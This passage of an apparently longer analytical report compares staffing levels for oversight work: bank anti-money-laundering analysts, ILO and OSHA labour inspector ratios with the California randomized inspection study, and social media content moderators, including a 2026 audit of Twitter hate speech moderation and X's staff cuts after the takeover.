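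Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank, which failed to act on what its own staff had found. The largest network, run by Da Ying Sze, moved over $470 million, much of it carried into branches as cash. Branch employees noticed and sent referrals, but a manager told them to stop for six months because an investigation was already open. Internal reports also flagged companies in Sze's network for unusual activity, but the only executive who received the reports did not read them carefully.

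In 2011, TD Bank switched off a rule that flagged large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly for a short time, and left it off for at least a decade. FinCEN found that the rule would have raised more than 150 alerts about another network, a group of companies posing as precious-metals dealers.

TD Bank's criminal penalty was nearly $1.9 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty, and the total across all agencies was $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). TD Bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. It had estimated that it would need almost three times as many people once new software began monitoring transactions the bank had left unmonitored.

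### Enforcement in 2026

Regulators had penalised other banks over staffing before TD Bank. CommunityBank of Texas paid $8 million for failures that Compliance Week links to understaffing. Jenner & Block's *New multi-front Enforcement Action Emphasizes Key AML Compliance Requirements* describes a case against Shinhan's American bank in which regulators blamed chronic understaffing for a backlog of alerts and late reports.

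Automated triage can have the same effect as a cap on alerts. In an April 2026 order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, the OCC found that the bank had greatly expanded its payment business without matching controls. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) dates the growth from 2020. According to Bradley's *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny* (2026), the bank's software automatically closed alerts that a person should have reviewed. A bank that counted only the alerts waiting for an analyst would then see no backlog. Bradley advises banks to make sure their staff and technology can absorb new business before taking it on.

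The largest of these recent penalties came in October, when the Treasury announced $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America for weak money-laundering controls and alleged sanctions violations (Appel, 2026, *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations*). Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* describes the case as a warning to banks that don't properly oversee their monitoring systems and don't have in-house investigators with real authority.

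### Would more analysts mostly read false alarms?

Banks can reasonably argue against hiring more analysts on the grounds that most alerts lead nowhere. U.S. Bank's look-back produced about one report for every 11 alerts, and such low precision makes finding rare harms labor-intensive. At two hours an alert, reviewing all 24,179 would take about 34 investigators a full year, more than the bank's entire team in 2012.

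TD Bank's experience also suggests that hiring people to read badly chosen alerts is a poor substitute for fixing the rules that produce them. In 2019 a consultant found that the bank's outdated rules raised so many alerts that staff had trouble concentrating on high-risk customers. The bank hired contractors to help clear its backlog, but employees complained that the contractors' "sub-par, shoddy" work caused more confusion.

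But the average precision of all alerts does not show what the next analyst would find. That depends on the alerts that the bank is currently leaving unread, and at U.S. Bank many of those were good:

| Review at U.S. Bank | Cases reviewed | Share reported or judged suspicious | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-threshold tests to October 2009 | 47 | 36% | Justice Department |
| Below-threshold tests in the year to November 2011 | not given | 50% on average | FinCEN |
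| Consultant's sample of accounts below the limits, about 2014 | 68 | 38% | FinCEN |
| Look-back under the 2015 order | 24,179 | about 9% | Justice Department |

At a 50% yield, an investigator would find one more case to report for every two extra alerts read, and at 9%, one for every 11. The look-back's yield was probably lower because it included many alerts further from the old thresholds and some from new rules. A bank can keep adding investigators until the next group of alerts yields too little to justify the cost. That point depends on the harm, since one real case in 11 alerts may be too few for minor fraud but plenty for planned murders.

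Better rules can reduce the number of analysts a bank needs, if the bank also checks what the new rules miss. For years, TD Bank adjusted its rules mainly to reduce false alarms, and reviewers told it in 2017 to pay attention to catching real cases as well. Suppose a bank tightens a rule and removes 1,000 alerts a month, 5% of which would have led to a report. Its analysts avoid 950 false alarms, but the bank also loses 50 reports, and it will not know unless someone reads a sample of the removed alerts.

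## The international ratio for labour inspectors

The best-known staffing ratio for labour inspectors is a 2006 benchmark from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It calls for one inspector per 10,000 workers in rich countries and fewer inspectors per worker in poorer ones. The ILO chose these figures because it considered them reasonable, not because it had measured harm. The hospital ratio of one nurse per 250 beds, by contrast, came from a study of infections. The United States has roughly a tenth of the workplace safety inspectors that the ILO benchmark would require. Good evidence shows that inspections prevent injuries, but it does not show how many inspectors a country needs.

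### What labour inspectors do

Labour inspectors check that employers obey the laws on safety, wages, working hours, child labour and other working conditions. If a furniture factory has taken the guards off its saws, an inspector can enter freely, examine the machines, question the workers and require the owner to put the guards back. Inspectors also advise employers on how to comply, and they tell the government about dangers that the law does not cover.

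The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Labour Inspection* (2011) quotes a former head of the ILO who called labour law without inspection "an essay in ethics". In most countries inspectors cannot prosecute an employer themselves. According to the article, they send a report to the public prosecutor, who can usually choose to drop the case.

The Labour Inspection Convention of 1947, a treaty that 135 countries had ratified by 2006, calls for a "sufficient number" of inspectors but, like Europe's rule for drug companies, gives no figure. Governments have to consider factors such as the number and size of workplaces and the size of the workforce. These factors can suggest different staffing levels. A country with 1,000 large factories may have as many workers as one with 100,000 small workshops, but inspectors in the second country would spend far more time travelling.

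### The four tiers of 2006

The ILO published its figures in a 2006 paper for its Governing Body, *Strategies and practice for labour inspection*. It called them "reasonable benchmarks" that countries "should approach", and was already using them to advise governments. The last column of the table below applies each figure to a country with 20 million workers.

| Type of economy | Benchmark | Inspectors for 20 million workers |
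|---|---|---|
| Industrial market economies | 1 per 10,000 workers | 2,000 |
| Industrialising economies | 1 per 15,000 workers | about 1,330 |
| Transition economies (moving from central planning to markets) | 1 per 20,000 workers | 1,000 |
| Less developed countries | 1 per 40,000 workers | 500 |

According to the paper, the ILO counts inspectors per worker because this was the only indicator it could compare between countries. Countries set their inspectors different priorities, so there is no official definition of "sufficient", and many countries have poor data. The paper acknowledges that no single measure is enough. It does not explain why the top tier is 10,000 rather than 5,000 or 20,000, and it cites no evidence on injuries for any of the tiers. It claims that better inspection reduces accidents, but does not link this to a particular number of inspectors.

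The lower inspector densities for poorer countries probably reflect what their governments can afford, since their workplaces are unlikely to be four times as safe. In most English-speaking African countries, the whole labour administration received at most 1% of the national budget. If a country moved from the lowest tier to the highest, its benchmark would quadruple even if its workplaces had not changed.

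ETUI-REHS's *ILO advocates an ambitious programme to strengthen labour inspection worldwide* (2006), a news item from a European trade union institute, presents the benchmarks as the first the ILO had defined. But the ILO did not ask its Governing Body to vote on them. The points for decision in the ILO's paper cover a general discussion of inspection, ways to strengthen it and a strategy for modernising it. The benchmarks are therefore a working rule, not a treaty obligation.

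Many countries were far from meeting the benchmarks. Bangladesh had 20 inspectors, or one for every 3.2 million workers. Some governments were hiring, but the paper does not link their plans to the benchmarks. France planned to recruit 700 inspectors by 2010 as part of a reform of its inspectorate, and Latvia was recruiting 39 after an audit.

The benchmarks were never added to the 1947 convention, which still requires only a sufficient number of inspectors. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022), also non-binding, advise governments not to give inspectors extra duties at the expense of their main work, and to keep them out of formal dispute settlement. They also recommend that other public bodies share data to help inspectors identify high-risk work. A government could meet its benchmark without following any of this advice.

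### Counting American inspectors

American unions have used the benchmark to argue for more inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, publishes an annual report called *Death on the Job*. The 2009 and 2015 editions both include a chart comparing the number of OSHA inspectors with the ILO benchmark.

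Campaigners and local newspapers also convert the number of inspectors into the time it would take them to visit every workplace. *Next OSHA Inspection* (Barab, 2026), a post on a workplace safety blog, quotes a West Virginia news site on the state's six federal inspectors, who cover more than 695,000 workers. They would need 186 years to visit each of the state's roughly 60,000 workplaces.

The national ratio has worsened for decades. OSHA had one inspector per 24,871 workers in 1980, and one per 84,937 in the AFL-CIO's 2025 report, according to Barab. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* cites the 2026 report's count of 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces. If the workforce has not grown since the previous report, those 1,651 inspectors are about one per 93,000 workers. Meeting the ILO benchmark would take about 15,300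 inspectors.

OSHA's hiring plans are much smaller. Its head, David Keeling, told Bloomberg Law in *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) that he wanted to start filling 180 vacant inspector posts. Filling them all would bring the ratio back to about one inspector per 84,000 workers, close to where it was a year earlier.

Inspector ratios can mislead when they count different groups of inspectors. Maine AFL-CIO's *55 years after OSHA opened its doors Trump administration attacks workers rights* cites the same 2026 report for a ratio of 5.0 inspectors per million workers, or one per 200,000. That figure makes sense only if it leaves out state inspectors. Someone who compared it with the previous year's figure of one per 84,937 would wrongly conclude that OSHA had lost more than half its inspectors.

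Comparing OSHA with the ILO benchmark also exaggerates the American shortfall. The ILO's figures cover all labour inspectors, whose work can include wages, working hours and child labour as well as safety. In the United States, separate agencies enforce wage law and inspect mines, so including their inspectors would bring the country somewhat closer to the benchmark. A ratio of safety reviewers to chatbot users would need a careful definition of who counts as a reviewer, because otherwise two people could calculate very different figures for the same company.

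### What happened after random inspections in California

Showing that inspections prevent injuries is difficult because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces. Inspected firms therefore often have more injuries than others, even if the visits help. Comparing a firm's injuries before and after a visit can have the opposite problem and make inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose a factory that usually has 10 injuries a year has 20 one year, which prompts an inspection. The next year it would probably have about 10 again, even without an inspection.

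Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let researchers avoid both problems. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 that had not been chosen, each in the same industry and part of the state and as close as possible in size.

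The study also had to deal with surveillance bias, because inspectors often find employers' OSHA injury logs incomplete and demand better records. After OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. Levine and colleagues instead counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives firms no new reason to record those differently.

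Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26%. If both figures are right, the average cost per injury fell by about 18%, so inspections may have reduced serious injuries the most. Levine (2012), testifying to a House subcommittee about the study, said there was evidence that the benefit lasted at least five years.

The study found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment, payroll and sales did not change significantly either. But the estimated effect on sales ranged from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study can't rule out a sizeable loss.

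Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial. The US Department of Labor disagreed in its review and rated the evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have its list of eligible firms, so they picked the comparison group by matching. That group might have included a few firms that Cal/OSHA had selected but its inspectors had then skipped. The department was still confident that inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Its judgement seems right. The matching is a weakness, but a smaller one than in most studies, because recent accidents did not prompt the inspections.

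Most earlier studies that Levine cites also found fewer injuries after at least some inspections, while several older ones found no effect. None of these earlier studies used random inspections.

### From one inspection to a number of inspectors

Levine and colleagues measured the effect of one inspection on the inspected firm. A staffing number also depends on how many inspections each inspector can make, and on how much good another inspection would do once inspectors had visited the most dangerous workplaces. The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, in hazardous industries in one state. It did not cover inspections that follow complaints or accidents, which make up about half of the national total.

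Its results can still give a rough idea of what an extra inspector is worth. Levine started from an estimate that work-related injuries and illnesses cost about $1,786 a year per American worker. The firms in the study had an average of 34 employees and about three times the usual risk, which gives roughly $183,000 a year per firm. If an inspection cuts this by 26% for five years, it saves about $230,000. Using the 9.4% fall in injuries instead gives about $86,000, which is the safer figure because claim costs may not represent all the costs of injuries.

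American inspectors each make roughly 50 inspections a year. (Levine's national total for 2006 and the ILO's count of inspectors from around that time imply 46, and the West Virginia figures imply 54.) At a saving of $86,000 per inspection, an inspector who visited only firms like those in the study would save about $4.3 million a year. Even if that inspector cost $200,000 a year, including travel and support, hiring more inspectors would be well worth it as long as there were similar firms left to inspect.

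The return would shrink as inspectors moved on to safer workplaces. The average American workplace has about 13 workers, so an inspection that cut injuries there by 9.4% would save only about $11,000 over five years. At 50 inspections a year, each inspector would still save more than $500,000. This estimate assumes that inspecting an ordinary office prevents the same share of injuries as inspecting a sawmill, which is doubtful because the office has fewer hazards to fix. These figures also leave out what employers spend on safety improvements.

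The fear of inspection could make extra inspectors more valuable than this. A firm may repair a machine because it has heard that inspectors are in the area, and the study could not measure that effect. If the comparison firms were more careful for this reason too, the benefit of having an inspectorate is larger than 9.4%. Savings and loan associations took more risks when their supervisors left Little Rock, which suggests that deterrence can matter a great deal.

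The California results therefore support hiring more inspectors than the United States has now, but they do not show whether to stop at one per 10,000 workers, one per 50,000 or some other number. Answering that would take a study of changes in staffing, which may now be possible because the number of federal inspectors fell from 768 to 618 between the AFL-CIO's last two reports, while the number of state inspectors fell only from 1,034 to 1,033. Researchers could compare compensation claims in states that rely on federal inspectors with those in states that run their own inspectorates. However, federal OSHA is also under pressure to rely more on advising employers and less on penalties, which could affect the results.

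### The case for a crude number

The ILO ratio is easy for outsiders to check and harder to manipulate than a workload estimate. U.S. Bank could limit its alerts to suit its staff, but a labour ministry cannot leave millions of workers out of the statistics.

A ministry can still define "inspector" loosely. If 100 inspectors spend 40% of their time settling disputes, the country has the equivalent of 60 full-time inspectors, but all 100 count in the ratio. The ILO's 2006 paper describes inspectorates with too little training and too little money for transport, and an inspector who cannot reach a factory counts as much as one who can. Meanwhile, South Africa and many other countries were combining separate visits to the same employer into one, which lets the same staff cover more workplaces but does not change the ratio.

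The ratio also treats every worker as equally at risk. Suppose an inspector visits 50 firms that each have ten injuries a year, and each visit prevents 9.4% of the firm's injuries. The visits would prevent 47 injuries a year. If each firm had only one injury a year, the same number of visits would prevent about five. Choosing the right firms can therefore matter more than doubling the number of inspectors. Staff who triage flagged conversations face a similar choice.

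The AFL-CIO's figure of 191 years for federal OSHA to visit every workplace has the same fault. It is based on visiting each workplace once, whereas inspectors return to dangerous factories and may never visit a small accountancy firm. Even with the 15,300 inspectors that the ILO benchmark implies, visiting every American workplace once would take about 16 years at each inspector's present pace.

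To use inspectors well, a regulator needs to know which inspections prevent injuries. Safety+Health's *Inspector General to OSHA* reports that auditors found OSHA measured activities more than outcomes and lacked the data to judge whether its programmes worked. The auditors urged OSHA to use a study of its site-targeting programme to decide where to send inspectors.

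## Content moderators on social media platforms

Labour inspectors have a rough international staffing benchmark, but content moderators, who decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules, have none. Facebook went from 4,500 moderators in 2016 to about 15,000 in 2018 after a series of scandals, and a well-known proposal to double that number included no calculation to support it. European law now requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they have but sets no minimum. The best evidence on how many moderators are enough comes from a 2026 audit of Twitter, which estimated that the company's reported staff could prevent only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech.

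### How Facebook reached 15,000 moderators

Around 2009, Facebook had 12 moderators and a single page of rules. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report, quotes one of them, Dave Willner, who says the team did not feel overwhelmed. Most of Facebook's 100 million users were American students and recent graduates, and so were most of the moderators. As the site grew, the company moved the work to outside contractors, which cost less and could hire quickly.

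| Year | Users | Moderators | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | 100 million | 12 | 8.3 million |
| 2013 | over 1 billion | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 2016 | 1.7 billion | 4,500 | 378,000 |
| 2020 | 2.5 billion | 15,000 | 167,000 |

The largest increases in moderation staff followed public outrage. In spring 2017, a man in Cleveland posted a video of himself shooting a 74-year-old, and a man in Thailand broadcast the murder of his baby daughter. Facebook took more than two hours to remove the first video and about a day to remove the second, which had some 370,000 views by then. In May, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would hire 3,000 more reviewers, bringing the total to 7,500 (Cooney, 2017, *Facebook to hire 3,000 more content reviewers after spate of violent videos*).

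Later that year, senators questioned Facebook about Russian interference in the 2016 election. According to The Independent, the company promised them it would double its safety and security staff to 20,000 by the end of 2018. That figure included many people who were not moderators. Facebook had 7,500 reviewers in July 2018, according to *Hard Questions* (Silver, 2018), a post by its vice president of operations. An update that December reported more than 30,000 safety and security staff, about half of them reviewers.

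Silver writes that Facebook has guidelines for how long each type of content might take to review, which it uses to plan staffing. She doesn't give the times, but other public figures allow a rough estimate of the staff needed. In 2020, users and software flagged more than three million items a day. Christopher Gray, a former moderator in Dublin, told Barrett that he was expected to handle 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift, although Facebook denies that its contractors enforce quotas. At 700 items a shift, three million items would take about 4,300 reviewers a day, or about 6,000 employees if each works five days a week.

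Facebook had two and a half times that many. Holidays, training, appeals and second opinions probably explain some of the difference, and slower cases explain more. An outsider who knew only the number of flags and Gray's pace would have greatly underestimated the staff needed.

### The proposal for 30,000

Barrett called the platforms' staffing "grossly inadequate" and recommended that Facebook double its moderators to 30,000 as a starting point. A larger staff would give moderators more time for difficult decisions and let them take turns on the most disturbing material and leave the queue for counselling. These are good reasons to hire, but Barrett doesn't calculate how many people each would require or give a reason to prefer 30,000 to 20,000 or 60,000.

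The error rate supports the case for more moderators. Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that Facebook's moderators were wrong in more than one in ten cases, which Barrett calculates as 300,000 mistakes a day. More time per case would probably reduce the errors, but by an unknown amount, since some come from unclear rules rather than haste.

Some failures called for moderators who knew particular languages, and hiring more English speakers would have done little to prevent them. In 2020, Facebook's moderators understood just over 50 languages between them, while the platform supported more than 100. Before the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed more than 250 people, moderate Muslims warned Facebook about the Tamil-language posts of a preacher who allegedly helped to plan the attacks. The company removed many of the posts, but about ten stayed up, including a call to kill non-Muslims.

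The work can also make moderators ill. Gray and others developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress after watching killings and child abuse, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. These risks affect staffing because if moderators could safely watch violent videos for only four hours a day instead of eight, reviewing them would take twice as many people. Barrett found that nobody knew what the safe limit was.

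Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, warned against getting "lazy" and sending more and more content to more reviewers. The company favoured a performance target, with an outside body setting a maximum prevalence, meaning how often users see harmful content that moderation has failed to remove. Companies that repeatedly exceeded the maximum could face fines, but each would decide how many moderators it needed. Barrett thought the idea worth studying but noted that companies might be tempted to undercount. Facebook never doubled its moderators and still had about 15,000 in 2023, according to figures cited by Lykouris and Weng.

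### What platforms have to publish in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year how many people moderate their content, broken down by official EU language. (Whether the duty extends to ChatGPT depends on its designation under the act, which a later section covers.)

TikTok's reports show a steep decline in its moderators for the EU, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024) to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Social Media Today). Most of the fall came in 2025, since TikTok still had 5,807 in December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Meanwhile TikTok's EU audience grew to 169 million in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and to 189 million a year later.

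| Period | EU moderators | EU monthly users | Users per moderator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 | 135.9 million | 21,600 | Euronews, Social Media Today |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | – | – | Euronews |
| December 2024 | 5,807 | – | – | Mobile Marketing Reads |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 48,400 | Social Media Today, Social Media Today |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 50,600 | Social Media Today |

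Each moderator therefore covers more than twice as many users as in late 2023. Software has taken over part of the work, so this increase doesn't prove that TikTok has too few moderators. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and software removed 94.1% of them without human review. The remaining 6.1 million come to about 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators must review far more than that, since they also see posts they decide to leave up, but the number of removals doesn't show how many.

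In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, none for Maltese or Irish, and eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian. If each works 30 productive hours a week, six people are just enough to keep one on duty around the clock.

### Twice as many moderators, or the right languages?

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a 2025 study, used these disclosures to compare YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter), Snapchat and LinkedIn. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages. About 16 million of X's EU users lived in countries where the platform had no moderator for the national language. The figure was about 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat.

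For X and YouTube, the study also estimated how much people posted in each language and divided the number of moderators by that amount. This exposure ratio is a better measure than moderators per user, because a language whose users mostly read needs less moderation than one whose users post a lot. If English had 100 moderators per million posts and Spanish had seven, Spanish would have 7% as many moderators per post as English.

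On X, Spanish and Arabic each had 7% of English's allocation of moderators, and Portuguese had 9%, according to The Media Leader. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. YouTube's allocation was more even. In the study, languages spoken mainly in the "Global South", including Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese, averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X. Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, also found large differences between languages in the platforms' European reports.

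These comparisons assume that a European report lists everyone who moderates a language. A company that left out a separate Spanish team for Mexico would appear to have fewer Spanish moderators than it does. Some languages may also need more moderators per post than others, because hate speech may be more common in them or harder for software to find. The study recommends that platforms publish how much content and how much harm they find in each language, along with how much their moderators can review.

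### An audit of one day on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured how much hate speech Twitter's moderation removed. They started with all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period beginning on September 21, 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting.

The sample contained 540,000 tweets from 12 groups, made up of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries where most tweets were in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Each group contributed 30,000 tweets chosen at random and another 15,000 drawn so that tweets with more likes, replies and shares were more likely to be selected.

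Three native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, using Twitter's policy. Swearing at a politician would count as offensive, and calling for violence against a religious group as hateful. The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even trained people working without a quota find it hard to distinguish offensive tweets from hateful ones.

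On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that this amounted to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, and that a typical user would see one roughly every two days.

Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The missing 20% includes tweets that users deleted themselves, so it overstates how much Twitter removed. Only 8.6% of the hateful tweets had disappeared because Twitter suspended the accounts that posted them.

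Harmless tweets disappear too, so the audit also compared hateful tweets with others. Hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a statistical model that covered several kinds of content, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points. Twitter could evidently remove unwanted material in bulk, mostly by suspending accounts, but it hardly did so for hate speech.

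Twitter also did not appear to deal with the worst cases first. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear if they called for violence, spread fastest, or had been judged hateful by all three annotators. The samples contained few tweets that called for violence, so the audit could have missed a modest difference.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, about five weeks into the five months. Tonneau and colleagues still attribute the low removal rate mainly to the earlier management, because most enforcement probably happens within weeks of posting, when the old team was still in place. An earlier study of English tweets supports this view, finding that Twitter had removed only 3.6% of hateful tweets from 2020 after a month.

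### Software ranks, people decide

In the next part of the audit, Tonneau and colleagues tested whether widely used hate speech detectors and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could do the job alone. None could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging a great many harmless ones. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best detectors scored highest, 38% were offensive but not hateful, and others quoted hateful language to criticise it.

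The detectors were much better at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated triage based on these scores. Software gives each tweet a score for how hateful it appears and multiplies it by the logarithm of its early engagement (its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, plus one). A tweet that looks hateful and is spreading quickly goes to the top. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else. Moderators then work down the list until they run out of time. The number of tweets they can cover is

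tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

The simulation assumes that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators independently review each tweet, so 1,000 moderators could cover about 267,000 tweets a day. The main outcome is the share of early engagement with hateful tweets that falls on the tweets moderators reach. Engagement is a proxy for exposure because the dataset did not record how many people saw each tweet.

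To model current staffing, the simulation used the number of moderators X reported for each language in October 2023. It assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech, matching its share of human moderation decisions in 2024. These moderators would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages X gave figures for. English, French and German users would get meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would get almost none.

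These headcounts date from after the takeover, when X had already cut staff. But the total number of moderators had fallen by only about 13% by May 2023 (see the Australian figures below), so Twitter's staffing in September 2022 was probably not much better.

### How exposure falls as moderators are added

The first moderators prevent the most harm because they read the tweets at the top of the list, and a few hateful tweets get most of the attention. In the random samples, two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of total engagement. Each additional moderator works further down the list, where hateful tweets are rarer and fewer people see them.

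It therefore matters whether a company wants to find hateful tweets or to keep people from seeing them. In English, preventing 80% of exposure would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, while finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 8.2%. (German is an exception, where finding 80% of the tweets would be somewhat cheaper than preventing 80% of the exposure.)

At the assumed wage of $20 an hour, 1.3% of revenue pays for roughly 1,100 moderators on duty each day. They would read about 300,000 English tweets, or well under 1% of the daily total. German would need about 470 moderators, and all eight languages together would need 21,665, so the six languages other than English and German account for about 20,000. X had 2,356 moderators in May 2023. If 31% of them worked on hate speech, that was about 730 people.

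The differences between languages come partly from volume. A thousand moderators could read about a fifth of all German tweets but only about half a percent of English ones. The differences also depend on how well the software ranks tweets. Detectors performed particularly badly in Turkish and Arabic, so moderators in those languages would have to read much further down the list. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction in exposure. Improving the software could therefore save more moderator time in Arabic than in German.

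The totals depend heavily on how carefully people review:

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators on duty each day, all eight languages | Cost for English, share of revenue | Cost for all eight, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The number of moderators needed to prevent 80% of exposure varies sixfold across the rows. Tonneau and colleagues chose three reviewers per tweet, more than platforms normally use, because individual reviewers often disagree about hate speech. They describe the resulting numbers as an upper bound.

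Other assumptions make the numbers too low. The simulation counts positions that are filled every day of the year, each requiring 2,920 hours of work. Someone who works five eight-hour days a week for 48 weeks puts in 1,920 hours, so the 1,100 English positions would need about 1,700 employees. Tonneau and colleagues mention a 6% addition, which allows for holidays but not weekends. The cost estimates also leave out managers, training and offices.

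The simulation also ranks a whole day's tweets at once and keeps every moderator fully occupied. In practice, tweets arrive continuously, and a team with no spare time builds up a backlog. Moderators who reached a hateful tweet five hours late would prevent much less exposure than in the simulation, which also assumes that they remove every hateful tweet they read.

An AI company could use the same method, but it couldn't review the most widely seen content first, as Twitter can, which is one of the method's main advantages. Usually only one person sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so the company would have no engagement to rank conversations by, and reviewing a harmful one would prevent only the harm from that conversation. A long conversation also takes far longer to review than the 36 seconds the simulation allows for a tweet.

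### Would fines make it worth paying?

Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines that regulators can impose. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, far more than the 1.3% that moderating English would cost. Moderating German would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the €50 million maximum under the German law then in force. They conclude that the fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice, as long as regulators enforce them.

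Spending 1.3% of revenue a year to avoid a fine of 10% of revenue pays off only if it lowers the yearly chance of the fine by at least 13 percentage points. The German law was in force when the tweets in the audit appeared, yet Twitter removed German hate speech no more often than hate speech in other languages. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, cost X €120 million, but it was for breaking transparency rules.

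The comparison with maximum fines is also weaker for the whole platform. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, more than the Digital Services Act's maximum fine of 6%. Given the simulation's margin of error, the cost could also exceed the British maximum. But no single regulator is responsible for all eight languages, so each would need to consider only part of that cost.

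### What X cut after the takeover

The most detailed account of X's staffing comes from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which used its legal powers to demand the figures. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares the day before Musk took over with the end of May 2023:

| Staff worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
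| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The 52% fall in moderators covers only the small group that X employed directly. Including contractors, the number of moderators fell 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356. The cut was much deeper among the engineers who build and maintain the detection tools. X also told eSafety that it had no staff working only on hateful conduct before or after the takeover.

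X took longer to respond to users' reports of hate speech. The median response time rose 20% for tweets, from 10 hours to 12, and 75% for direct messages, from 16 hours to 28. The delays for reports about direct messages mattered more because X had no software to detect hate speech in those messages and relied entirely on users' reports.

Reports of hateful conduct were also rising, at least in Australia. X told eSafety that it received about 865,000 Australian reports in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, so the daily average rose from about 3,100 to 3,800. If reports grew at the same rate worldwide, the number per moderator rose by roughly 40%. Moderators would then have had less spare time, and delays could easily have grown faster than the workload. The loss of engineers may also have slowed replies, and the two effects can't be separated with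 these figures.

X supplied all these numbers itself. eSafety found that several of X's answers were wrong, irrelevant or seriously incomplete, although X later corrected some of them.

### Hate speech after the takeover

Two studies that eSafety cites found more hate speech on the platform after the takeover. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, counted antisemitic tweets in English from June 2022 to February 2023. The weekly average rose from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 afterwards. Researchers at the University of Southern California tracked users who posted hate speech and found that the average amount they posted per day nearly doubled.

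Judging by X's own records, hate speech in Australia barely increased after the takeover. From user reports there, the company confirmed about 7,400 breaches of its hateful conduct policy before the takeover (27 a day) and 6,200 in the shorter period afterwards (29 a day). These counts depend on what X's moderators found, so they are subject to a surveillance bias that the two outside studies avoid.

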